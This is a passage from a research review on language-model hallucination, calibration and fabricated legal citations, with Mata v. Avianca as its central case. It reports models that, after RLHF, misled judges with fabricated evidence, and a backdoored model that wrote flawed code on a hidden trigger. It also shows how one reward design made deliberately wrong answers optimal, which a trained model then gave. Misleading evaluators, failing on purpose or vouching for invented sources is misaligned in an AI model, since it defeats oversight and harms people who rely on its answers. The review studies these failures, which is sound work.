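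The researchers then hired 35 people, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge answers to 250 questions. The judges could read the passage but had only three minutes per question, and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct judgments.

In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward imitates how the students checked programs, and its correlation with their judgments (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different students' judgments (0.63).

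| Reward used in training | Rise in approval of all outputs | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

RLHF barely increased how often the models were correct, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect more correct answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise there can't be due to a change in which questions it failed. With the second reward model, the judges did worse than random guessing.

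The judges' comments help explain why. After RLHF, the model defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Fabricating evidence about a supplied passage is a faithfulness failure. In the programming task, the models wrote programs that were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the judges' tests despite being partly wrong.

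Wen and colleagues' models became misleading through ordinary RLHF, without the researchers intending it. In earlier studies, researchers had made models misleading on purpose, through prompts, training data or rewards. One such model wrote flawed programs whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and a detector based on its internal states identified the behavior almost perfectly. The same method did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models.

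The main limits are the time pressure on judges and the size of the models, none of which had more than 7 billion parameters. With an hour per passage, judges would probably have caught more errors. The models also had to answer every question, so the experiment shows that preference training can amplify an inherited failure by making wrong answers more convincing, but not that it makes models guess instead of abstaining.

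### An attempt to produce overconfidence deliberately

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs, also damages calibration. The training was designed to make Qwen3-8B, an open model, agree confidently with wrong answers. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

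Calibration error barely increased on 1,000 exam questions. It was 9.7 percent for the original model, 9.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct trivia answers, and 10.3 percent after the sycophancy training. Chance could easily produce differences this small (p = 0.38 and 0.41), although the paper's title uses the word "collapse".

The result doesn't show that sycophancy training is harmless. The training lasted only 750 steps, and beforehand the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer options, while the reward was based on what the model wrote. The studies of calibration found that the confidence in a model's probabilities and the confidence it expresses in writing can change separately.

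### Rewards for caution

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The resulting model sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it first said that too many factors were involved for anyone to predict the result accurately, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

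Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had rewarded hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same. They didn't test this explanation, but the bias they suspected is the opposite of the open reward model's bias against hedging. Instructions to raters may therefore outweigh their ordinary preferences. The pumpkin answer also illustrates that hedging is useful only if it separates doubtful claims from safe ones.

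Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made that separation part of the reward. Their version of Llama 2 7B writes a paragraph on a topic, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The reward is −0.5 if the reader gives the correct answer 60 percent, and −4.6 if a confidently wrong paragraph leads the reader to give it 1 percent. Band and colleagues report that their model was significantly better calibrated than models tuned for factuality, with comparable accuracy.

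### Preferences for factual answers

Preference training can also reduce false statements if the preferred answer is the more factual one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) created such preferences without human raters. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write several short biographies of the same person and answer questions about medical conditions several times. GPT-3.5 then split each text into claims, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The researchers labeled the text with the larger share of supported claims in each pair as the preferred answer, then trained the Llama model on these pairs with DPO.

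A second version, which did not need Wikipedia, turned each claim into a question, had a Llama model answer it 20 times, and used the agreement between the answers to estimate whether the claim was true.

The table gives the average number of true and false statements per answer for Llama 2 on people and conditions that were not in the training set.

| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical answers, true | Medical answers, false |
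|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Preferences based on Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Preferences based on agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on preferences based on Wikipedia cut false statements by more than half in biographies and by nearly half in medical answers. It also increased the number of true statements, so the model didn't become more accurate just by writing less. Llama 2 Chat wrote more false statements per biography than the SFT model because its biographies were longer, although a slightly larger share of its statements was true. Meta trained the chat model separately, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

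The automatic checker supplied both the training signal and the scores, so the model could have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. The share of true statements still rose after retraining, from 58 to 85 percent in biographies and from 66 to 84 percent in medical answers. However, GPT-4 rated the retrained Llama 1 as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5 percent of 40 questions, so raters who prefer a friendly tone might have chosen the less accurate text.

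In these experiments, training on pairs of answers increased or reduced false statements depending on how the preferred answer was chosen, so preference training does not always increase hallucination. The results contrast with FLAME, where rewarding longer, more detailed answers led to more falsehoods.

### Answers graded by a program

Many developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, such as math problems. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and usually gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This reward doesn't involve human preferences, but it favors guessing just as right-or-wrong tests do. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) raises the concern that such training increases hallucination.

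Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small open models to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the models generally became the most overconfident of those compared. Overconfidence in a finished assistant therefore doesn't prove that human raters caused it.

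A reward can also depend on the stated confidence c. One scheme pays 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

2pc − c²

which is highest when c equals p, where it comes to p². Stating the true probability is the best policy, and a better chance of being right always earns more. In the experiments, this reward produced well-calibrated models with nearly the same accuracy as the reward for correctness alone.

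Doubling the weight on calibration makes failing on purpose the better policy whenever the chance of success, p, is below one half. The rewards become 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −2c² for a wrong one, so the best average reward for an honest attempt is 2p² − p, which is negative in that range. When p is 0.3, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

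A model trained this way on a reading task did just that, mostly on the harder questions. Its accuracy was 53 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent when training rewarded correctness alone. On one set of math problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Tan and colleagues count abstentions as wrong, and some of the models' wrong answers were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user might welcome that reply to a question the model can't answer, but not to the easy math problems it would otherwise have solved about half the time.

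Another approach lets the user set the accuracy the model must meet. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a target such as 90 percent in the prompt and trained the model to answer only if it could meet that target. Their reward uses the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, which penalizes errors more heavily at higher targets. An earlier team had tried this and found that the model ignored the target.

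He et al. trace the failure to the training algorithm. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized rewards are still 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. The normalized rewards are again 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

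Without the division, the second group gives 5 and −5, so the penalty has an effect. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19 to about 49 percent, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent. When they restored the division, the model again responded almost identically to every target.

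Training with targets worked least well on a version of SimpleQA, whose questions are closest to the birthday example. Even a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, got only about 8 percent of them right when it had to answer. The training made it abstain more, but its accuracy on the questions it still answered was an average of 37 percentage points below the requested level, the same as after ordinary training for correctness. The researchers had trained it on math problems and questions about supplied texts, and what it learned about when to abstain carried over poorly to facts it had to recall from memory.

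## Public incidents and fabricated legal citations

Most people learned from public incidents that chatbots make things up. Unlike experiments, these incidents don't let researchers change one stage of training and keep the rest fixed. The best documented incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which two lawyers relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel reconstructed the events from sworn statements, a hearing and the chat history.

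### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

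Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. ChatGPT replied that the answer depends on the country where the lawsuit is filed, then stated that bankruptcy does pause it, without citing any cases. ChatGPT kept supplying cases as Schwartz next told it to "provide case law" for this position, then asked for specific holdings in federal cases, and then wrote "show me more cases".

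All of these prompts assumed that such cases existed. The question about eating socks after meditating, which InstructGPT answered by citing imaginary experts, also assumed its premise was true. If no court had ruled the way Schwartz hoped, the only truthful reply was that there were no such cases.

Castel examined the fake decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* most closely. It names three real appeals judges, one of whom sits on a different court from the other two. Its docket number and reporter citation belong to other cases. It starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes one by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes type without explanation. The decision cites several others that don't exist and some real ones that are irrelevant. Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

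The *Varghese* decision is a fabrication rather than a popular myth, since nobody had written about it before. Each part looks like something from a court decision, but the parts don't fit together. A text predictor that has learned the form of legal writing but has no particular case to recall would plausibly write this way.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of them. The judge couldn't find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not genuine. On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

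Schwartz had already looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up. Castel did not believe that Schwartz had suspected nothing until May.

In June, Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge named as having written one of the fake decisions. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. The penalty was more for what the lawyers did after ChatGPT's mistake than for the mistake itself. He found that they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the facts and making misleading statements, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

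### Inventing a case and vouching for it

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

It is unclear how much this assurance mattered. In his first affidavit, Schwartz implied that it had misled him. Two weeks later, he swore that he had asked for it only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, when both sets of false papers were already with the court and he strongly suspected that the case was not real. If this second account is true, the assurance can't have caused either filing. Castel called Schwartz's explanations shifting and contradictory.

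ChatGPT's invention of the cases and its assurance that they were real may also have different causes. When Schwartz asked for cases, ChatGPT filled in names, dates and numbers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A base model could easily do the same. But when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, he was asking about a specific case, and ChatGPT could have expressed doubt or said that it had no way to check.

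One possible cause of the assurance predates preference training. Ortega and colleagues argued that a model which imitates people can treat its own output as evidence. In ordinary text, a writer who has just described a court decision in detail will usually confirm that it exists, so a base model might also continue with "yes". In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in recent chat models, where between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. But they tested finished assistants, and their follow-up questions didn't challenge the references.

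Preference training could also have contributed, because raters and reward models tend to favor answers that sound sure. Post-trained models are more confident in answers presented as their own, and this could have contributed too if preference training causes it. A habit of agreeing with the user is a weaker explanation, because Schwartz had asked whether the other cases were fake, and agreement would have meant saying yes.

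Nobody has run Schwartz's requests on ChatGPT's base model or its SFT version, so the incident doesn't show which training stage produced the fake cases or the assurance. But it is strong evidence that a lawyer relied on ChatGPT, that the usual checks failed, and that his opponents and the court lost time and money as a result.

### Galactica, a science model without preference training

A useful comparison for invented references is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released as a public demo a few months earlier, in November 2022. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta withdrew the demo on 17 November, after three days of criticism and about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

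Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica, whose largest version has 120 billion parameters, to predict a collection of 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83 percent of which came from scientific papers. They also included ready-made tasks, such as questions with answers, summaries and dialogues. These made up only 0.3 percent of the collection, but they resemble the material that SFT uses, so the imitation argument could apply to Galactica to a small degree.

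The training had no stage based on human preferences. Willison (2023) quotes a member of the team who called the demo a "base model without checks". One purpose of the demo was to learn what scientists would ask, which would have helped with later instruction tuning and RLHF. The team member also said the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations.

Galactica made things up when the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) tested it in *Experiment with GALACTICA*. He asked it for an encyclopedia article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant. The resulting article described a test of general relativity called GP-B and included a warning not to confuse it with Gravity Probe B. GP-B is short for Gravity Probe B, which did not measure the gravitational constant.

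The blog AI Weirdness tested a smaller version that Meta had released for download. When asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, the model gave the year 1939 and a book called *A History of the Laser*, by Malkin. The book doesn't exist, the laser was invented after 1939, and nobody has demonstrated room-temperature fusion. The prompt contained a false premise, as Schwartz's may have, and the model again supplied a matching reference.

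Users of the online demo had the same experience. The Signpost (2022), a newspaper for Wikipedia editors, mentions an article about Soviet bears in space that Galactica supported with fake citations. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* (2022), Galactica sometimes attributed invented papers to real authors. ChatGPT later attributed the invented case *Varghese* to real judges.

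Galactica's false answers also sounded authoritative. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers who asked it about their own fields report that it used the right technical terms but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. No rater had rewarded Galactica for sounding sure, but it had learned from scientific papers, which usually present their findings with confidence. An authoritative tone in a false answer therefore does not reliably indicate preference training, though preference training can strengthen that tone.

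People tend to share the worst outputs, so these examples don't show how often Galactica invented references. In a related test, Taylor and colleagues gave the model passages from papers up to the point where a reference appeared, and had it predict which paper was cited next. The smallest version, with 125 million parameters, was right 7.1 percent of the time, and the largest 36.6 percent. On a separate set of 110 scientific concepts outside machine learning, the largest version named the paper that introduced the concept 69.1 percent of the time.

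Some of the remaining answers named a real paper other than the one the author had cited. The researchers report that smaller versions of the model were more likely to invent titles. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references partly because they have limited room to store real ones.

Meta's head of AI research told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models of its time, but the article gives no figures. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the largest Galactica scored 26 percent, while two larger general-purpose models, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21 and 19 percent. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular myths, so this small advantage has little bearing on whether they invent papers.

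Galactica is good evidence that a model can invent references without preference training. It can't show how many of ChatGPT's invented references came from pretraining, because the two models differed in data, size and how people used them. It also gives no evidence about the assurance that invented references were real, because none of these accounts describes a user asking Galactica to confirm a reference.

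### What the count of court decisions measures

Many similar cases followed *Mata v. Avianca*. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material, most of it fake citations. It contained about 160 decisions in July 2025, about 712 at the end of that year, 912 in late January 2026 and more than 2,100 by October 2026.

The count can rise even if models aren't getting worse, because it depends on every step that leads to a decision entering the database. Someone has to use AI for a legal document and file the result without catching the error. Then an opponent or judge has to notice the error, the court has to address it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin has to hear about the decision.

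Suppose that people use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and that 4 percent of these contain a fake case. That makes 400 filings, and if a quarter of them lead to a recorded decision, the database grows by 100. A few years later, people use AI for 40,000 filings, but only 2 percent contain a fake case. That makes 800, and because judges now know what to look for, half of them lead to a recorded decision. The database grows by 400, four times as many as before, although the error rate has halved. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the real count can't be turned into a rate.)

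The 50 newest decisions listed in late January 2026 illustrate how much the count depends on the people who file material and report decisions. In 28 of them, the person who filed the material had no lawyer, and such litigants may lack the training and paid databases to check a citation. Lawyers were responsible in 21 cases and a prosecutor in one. Several entries credit a volunteer who sent in the decision. The 50 decisions span 15 days, a pace that suggests much of the rise of about 200 since the end of December came from older decisions that people had only just found.

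In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court didn't establish whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin ran it through his own citation checker, which identified at least two. As such tools spread, courts will probably find fake citations that they would once have missed.

The database has even less information about particular models. Only three of the 50 entries name a product, and two of those involve ChatGPT. In the third, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case taken from Bloomberg Law, a legal information service, and the court refused to punish what it considered an honest mistake. Most of the other entries list the AI tool only as "implied". Without knowing the model, nobody can tell how it was trained or compare it with its base version.

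The count also misses errors, because Charlotin doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and no database can include a fabrication nobody noticed. The 2,100 decisions are solid evidence that people keep relying on unchecked output, more than three years after *Mata v. Avianca* received worldwide publicity. To learn how often models make such errors, researchers have to choose the questions themselves and check every answer.

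### Measured rates of legal hallucination

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked chat models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent of answers for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The models also often failed to correct false premises in a question, a weakness that Schwartz's prompts may have exposed. Most federal cases are obscure, so these rates would overstate how often the models hallucinate about famous decisions.

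Many companies hoped to solve the problem by adding retrieval from real legal documents. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that work this way and found that they still hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, even if every case it cited was real.

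Fan and colleagues reused about 200 of these questions in HalluHard and added 50 new ones based on California bar exams. One is whether a court may hear testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had talked the night before about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model being tested must cite sources for its answer, and a second model then generates two follow-up questions. An automatic judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't contain the claimed content.

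The table gives the share of checked claims about legal questions that were hallucinated.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 46.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 55.7% | not tested |
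| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 70.0% | not tested |

These models were among the best available at the start of 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering lowered its rate, though not steadily, to 28.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting, 33.5 percent at the middle one and 25.7 percent at the highest. Web search helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, even though it greatly reduced GPT-5.2's errors on research, medical and coding questions.

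The two percentages can't be compared directly, because Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted claims. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that the best models of early 2026 were no better than the tools Magesh and colleagues had tested. If each claim has a 33.5 percent chance of being hallucinated and the claims are independent, an answer with five claims has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure. HalluHard also requires detailed citations, which creates more ways to fail.

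The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims. Its verdicts matched theirs 97 percent of the time on whether a reference was correct and 87.9 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Those claims came from answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy may differ on legal ones.

On the same research questions, 28.1 percent of GPT-5.2's claims and 38.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's had a faulty reference without web search. With search, this fell to 6.4 and 7.0 percent. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5 percent of Claude's. If the pattern is similar for law, a lawyer who uses such a model with search is much less likely to get a case that doesn't exist, but will still often get a real one that doesn't support the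 argument.

Models may also handle made-up names in a question better than their fabricated cases suggest. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and papers that were either obscure or made up. The models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that models have a signal for unfamiliar names. Schwartz's requests contained no unfamiliar case name that could have triggered such a signal, because he asked ChatGPT to find cases and the names first appeared in its replies.

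## What was documented before the public incidents, and what was new

Steven Schwartz testified that it never occurred to him ChatGPT could invent a court case. When he used it in early 2023, researchers had been publishing examples of invented text for almost eight years, and OpenAI had warned of false answers on the day it released ChatGPT. But these warnings did not cover everything that went wrong in his case.

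### Invented text from 2015 to 2018

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained a small network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia to predict the next character. One sample contained a Yahoo web address, and Karpathy noted that it didn't exist and that the model "just hallucinated it". A separate sample included the start of a journal citation, with the identifier "Cerling Nonforest Department". Another network, trained on Paul Graham's essays, inserted a footnote number, and Karpathy wrote that he liked how it had learned to support its own arguments.

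Nobody would have relied on Karpathy's samples, because the sentences around the links were gibberish. But they show that a network can learn what a citation looks like without human ratings, and before it can write a sensible sentence. Karpathy found the output amusing and didn't discuss what harm it might do.

By November 2018, neural networks could write fluent sentences, and Reiter had warned that invented content could cause harm. He considered it completely unacceptable in texts that convey medical, financial or engineering information. He also objected to it in consumer products, since a customer who reads that the coffee shop Cotto is cheap may go there and find it expensive. But he was writing about systems that turn a table of data into text, so anyone with the table could catch the error, whereas a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases has no such table to check.

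### Warnings about law and medicine in 2021

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the warnings became more specific. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large pretrained models, includes a section on law by Peter Henderson, Lucia Zheng and colleagues. They imagined a model that drafts a court brief, and wrote that it must not make up facts, which models at the time did, and that false statements can get attorneys sanctioned. Schwartz's firm filed its brief about a year and a half later.

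But the warning takes up only two sentences. Henderson and colleagues gave far more space to an exchange in which GPT-3 correctly explained that courts don't enforce exorbitant damages clauses, then awarded a buyer $1 million for the late delivery of a Toyota Corolla. So the legal error they demonstrated was the misuse of a real rule. They also thought legal briefing was probably beyond the models of the time, so they had little reason to expect lawyers to file such briefs soon.

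Cyphert (2021), in *A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article*, focused on lawyers' professional duties. She predicted that a lawyer who submitted GPT-3's writing to a court without careful review would face discipline, just as if a paralegal had written it. She was right about the discipline but expected different errors. She warned of biased output and of "silly mistakes", which she compared to a brief in which autocorrect had changed the legal term "sua sponte" to "sea sponge". She also expected GPT-3 to repeat arguments from earlier motions, which would make it a poor tool for overturning precedent. ChatGPT instead gave Schwartz invented precedents.

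The fullest warning came in December 2021, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* by Weidinger and colleagues. It explains that training text contains fiction, jokes and misinformation, and that even a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones. For example, a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala later proved a theorem based on a similar idea.

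Weidinger and colleagues also described how false information could cause harm. Wrong information about a medicine's dose could lead users to harm themselves, and false advice about which drugs or weapons are legal could lead someone to commit a crime. In one invented exchange, a user asks what to do about constant fights with his wife, and the model cites a study, "VanDjik, 2021", that supposedly found "physical escalation" helpful in 65 percent of cases. They labeled this as fabricated information, so they had anticipated that a model could invent a citation that lends authority to bad advice. Their examples involve harm to ordinary users and the people around them, not to the clients of a professional who failed to check the model's output.

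They also argued that a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. Suppose that each model answers 1,000 questions. The poor model makes 500 errors, but its users check nearly everything and miss only 1 error in 100, so they act on 5. The good model makes 10 errors, but its users have stopped checking, so they act on all 10. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

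### What OpenAI disclosed

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in early 2022 that InstructGPT still made up facts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same methods. The first limitation OpenAI listed in its post introducing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI also explained why this is hard to fix.

One difficulty is that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Another is that training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI also blamed supervised training, for the same reason Leo Gao had given a year earlier in the imitation argument.

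All of these difficulties arise after pretraining. OpenAI was explaining why the problem is hard to fix, but a reader could easily conclude that RLHF causes the false answers. In the same post, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful outputs. It also compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. The comparison shows progress, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF because both models were trained with it.

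OpenAI also disclosed that its raters were biased toward longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It gave this as a reason for ChatGPT's wordiness but did not connect it with false statements. The FLAME study later made that connection.

The post doesn't mention invented references. In it, OpenAI asks users for feedback on problems it was "not already aware of" and presents admitting mistakes and challenging incorrect premises as benefits of the dialogue format. ChatGPT did neither when Schwartz asked it for cases and then asked whether they were real.

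### Invented references before and after ChatGPT

GPT-3 could probably invent references as easily as it invented a career for Kyunghyun Cho, but dated reports of fake references from before ChatGPT are hard to find. *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, published in Scientific American in June 2022, describes how the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström asked GPT-3 for a 500-word thesis with references. She "stood in awe" as it placed them where they belonged. Slashdot's post of the same title quotes her as calling them "well-grounded references", but a later copy of the article doesn't contain "well-grounded". A well-placed reference can still be fake, so we can't tell from her praise whether the cited works existed.

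Jeltsch gives a clearer example in *GPT-3 is hallucinating again*. Jeltsch asked GPT-3 for five references on supervision agreements at universities, then for their identifiers, and a reference manager found no record for them. It is unclear whether Jeltsch ran this test before or after ChatGPT's release.

The dates are firmer for other models. In early 2022, InstructGPT cited imaginary experts on eating socks. Galactica produced fake citations in public two weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

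ChatGPT's users were reporting made-up references within weeks of its release, before Schwartz submitted his cases. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022) records a complaint from the forum Hacker News. The user had found little on the mathematics of lists through Google and was delighted with ChatGPT's suggestions until every reference and link turned out to be made up. Some of the authors were real but had never published papers with those titles. One link led to a paper on "grain mixes for subgrade layers". In the same thread, a commenter explained that this was called hallucination and considered it the biggest flaw of "GPT-3 interfaces like ChatGPT".

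There is less evidence about what ChatGPT did when users challenged it. Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* reconstructs the timeline of *Mata v. Avianca* from court documents, including screenshots in which ChatGPT said that the fake cases were real. The screenshots are the earliest clear example of such an assurance.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog on academic publishing, describes a conversation from a few months earlier in which ChatGPT admitted to a fabrication and apologized instead of defending it. Asked how the mistake had happened, ChatGPT cited its lack of information after 2021, which doesn't explain why it would attribute findings to a made-up source. ChatGPT could therefore either defend or retract a fabrication, and single conversations can't show which was more common.

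### A test for novelty

This section assesses what was new in the behavior, its cause and its consequences separately, using ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the cutoff. A behavior counts as recorded if someone had published an example from a real system before then, and its cause counts as understood if there was evidence for an explanation. A consequence counts as foreseen if someone had described what would happen when people relied on the output.

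| Failure | Earliest source found | Where it came from | Behavior recorded? | Cause understood? | Consequence foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Karpathy, 2015 | Research | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Invented citations | Karpathy, 2015, as gibberish; Galactica, 2022, as believable text | Research, then a public demo | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Confident assurance when challenged | Screenshots in *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 (Willison) | Public use | No | Only a theory | No |
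| Loss of calibration | Kadavath and colleagues, 2022 | Research | Yes | Partly | Not clearly |
| Raters misled by fluent errors | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, as a suspicion about shortcuts | Research | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Errors despite retrieval | Krishna and colleagues; Shuster and colleagues, both 2021 | Research | Yes | Partly | Not clearly |
| Professionals filing unchecked output | The brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Public use | No | Partly | Mostly |

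Tait's complaint about "hallucination of matches" dates from 1982, but it concerned a program that read articles, not one that had learned to write.

Assuring users that an invented source is real is the behavior most likely to be new. Ortega and colleagues' 2021 theory of delusion had already offered a possible explanation, but nobody had tested it on a chatbot that had just invented a source. Earlier examples may also be lacking because of how people used the models. GPT-3 continued a text, while ChatGPT's conversational format made it natural to ask whether a case was real.

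Ziegler and colleagues only suspected that their raters took shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues (2023) and Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how fluent errors mislead people. These findings came after ChatGPT's release, but from controlled experiments rather than public use.

Companies ignored, or didn't know about, published results on retrieval. Shuster and colleagues had found that retrieval reduced false statements but did not eliminate them. Two years later, the legal technology company Casetext told customers that its assistant "does not make up facts" because it answered only from reliable sources. *Hallucination-Free?*, which first appeared in May 2024, quotes this claim and found errors in other commercial tools that use retrieval.

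Lawyers had also submitted unchecked filings before the public incidents. Henderson and colleagues mention a 2019 case in which a lawyer relied on Google Translate to argue that a previous lawyer had mistranslated a plea deal. A federal court in Puerto Rico discussed a fake citation even earlier, in 2009, but such fakes were rare then, and a person had to make them up.

### Known failures or new discoveries

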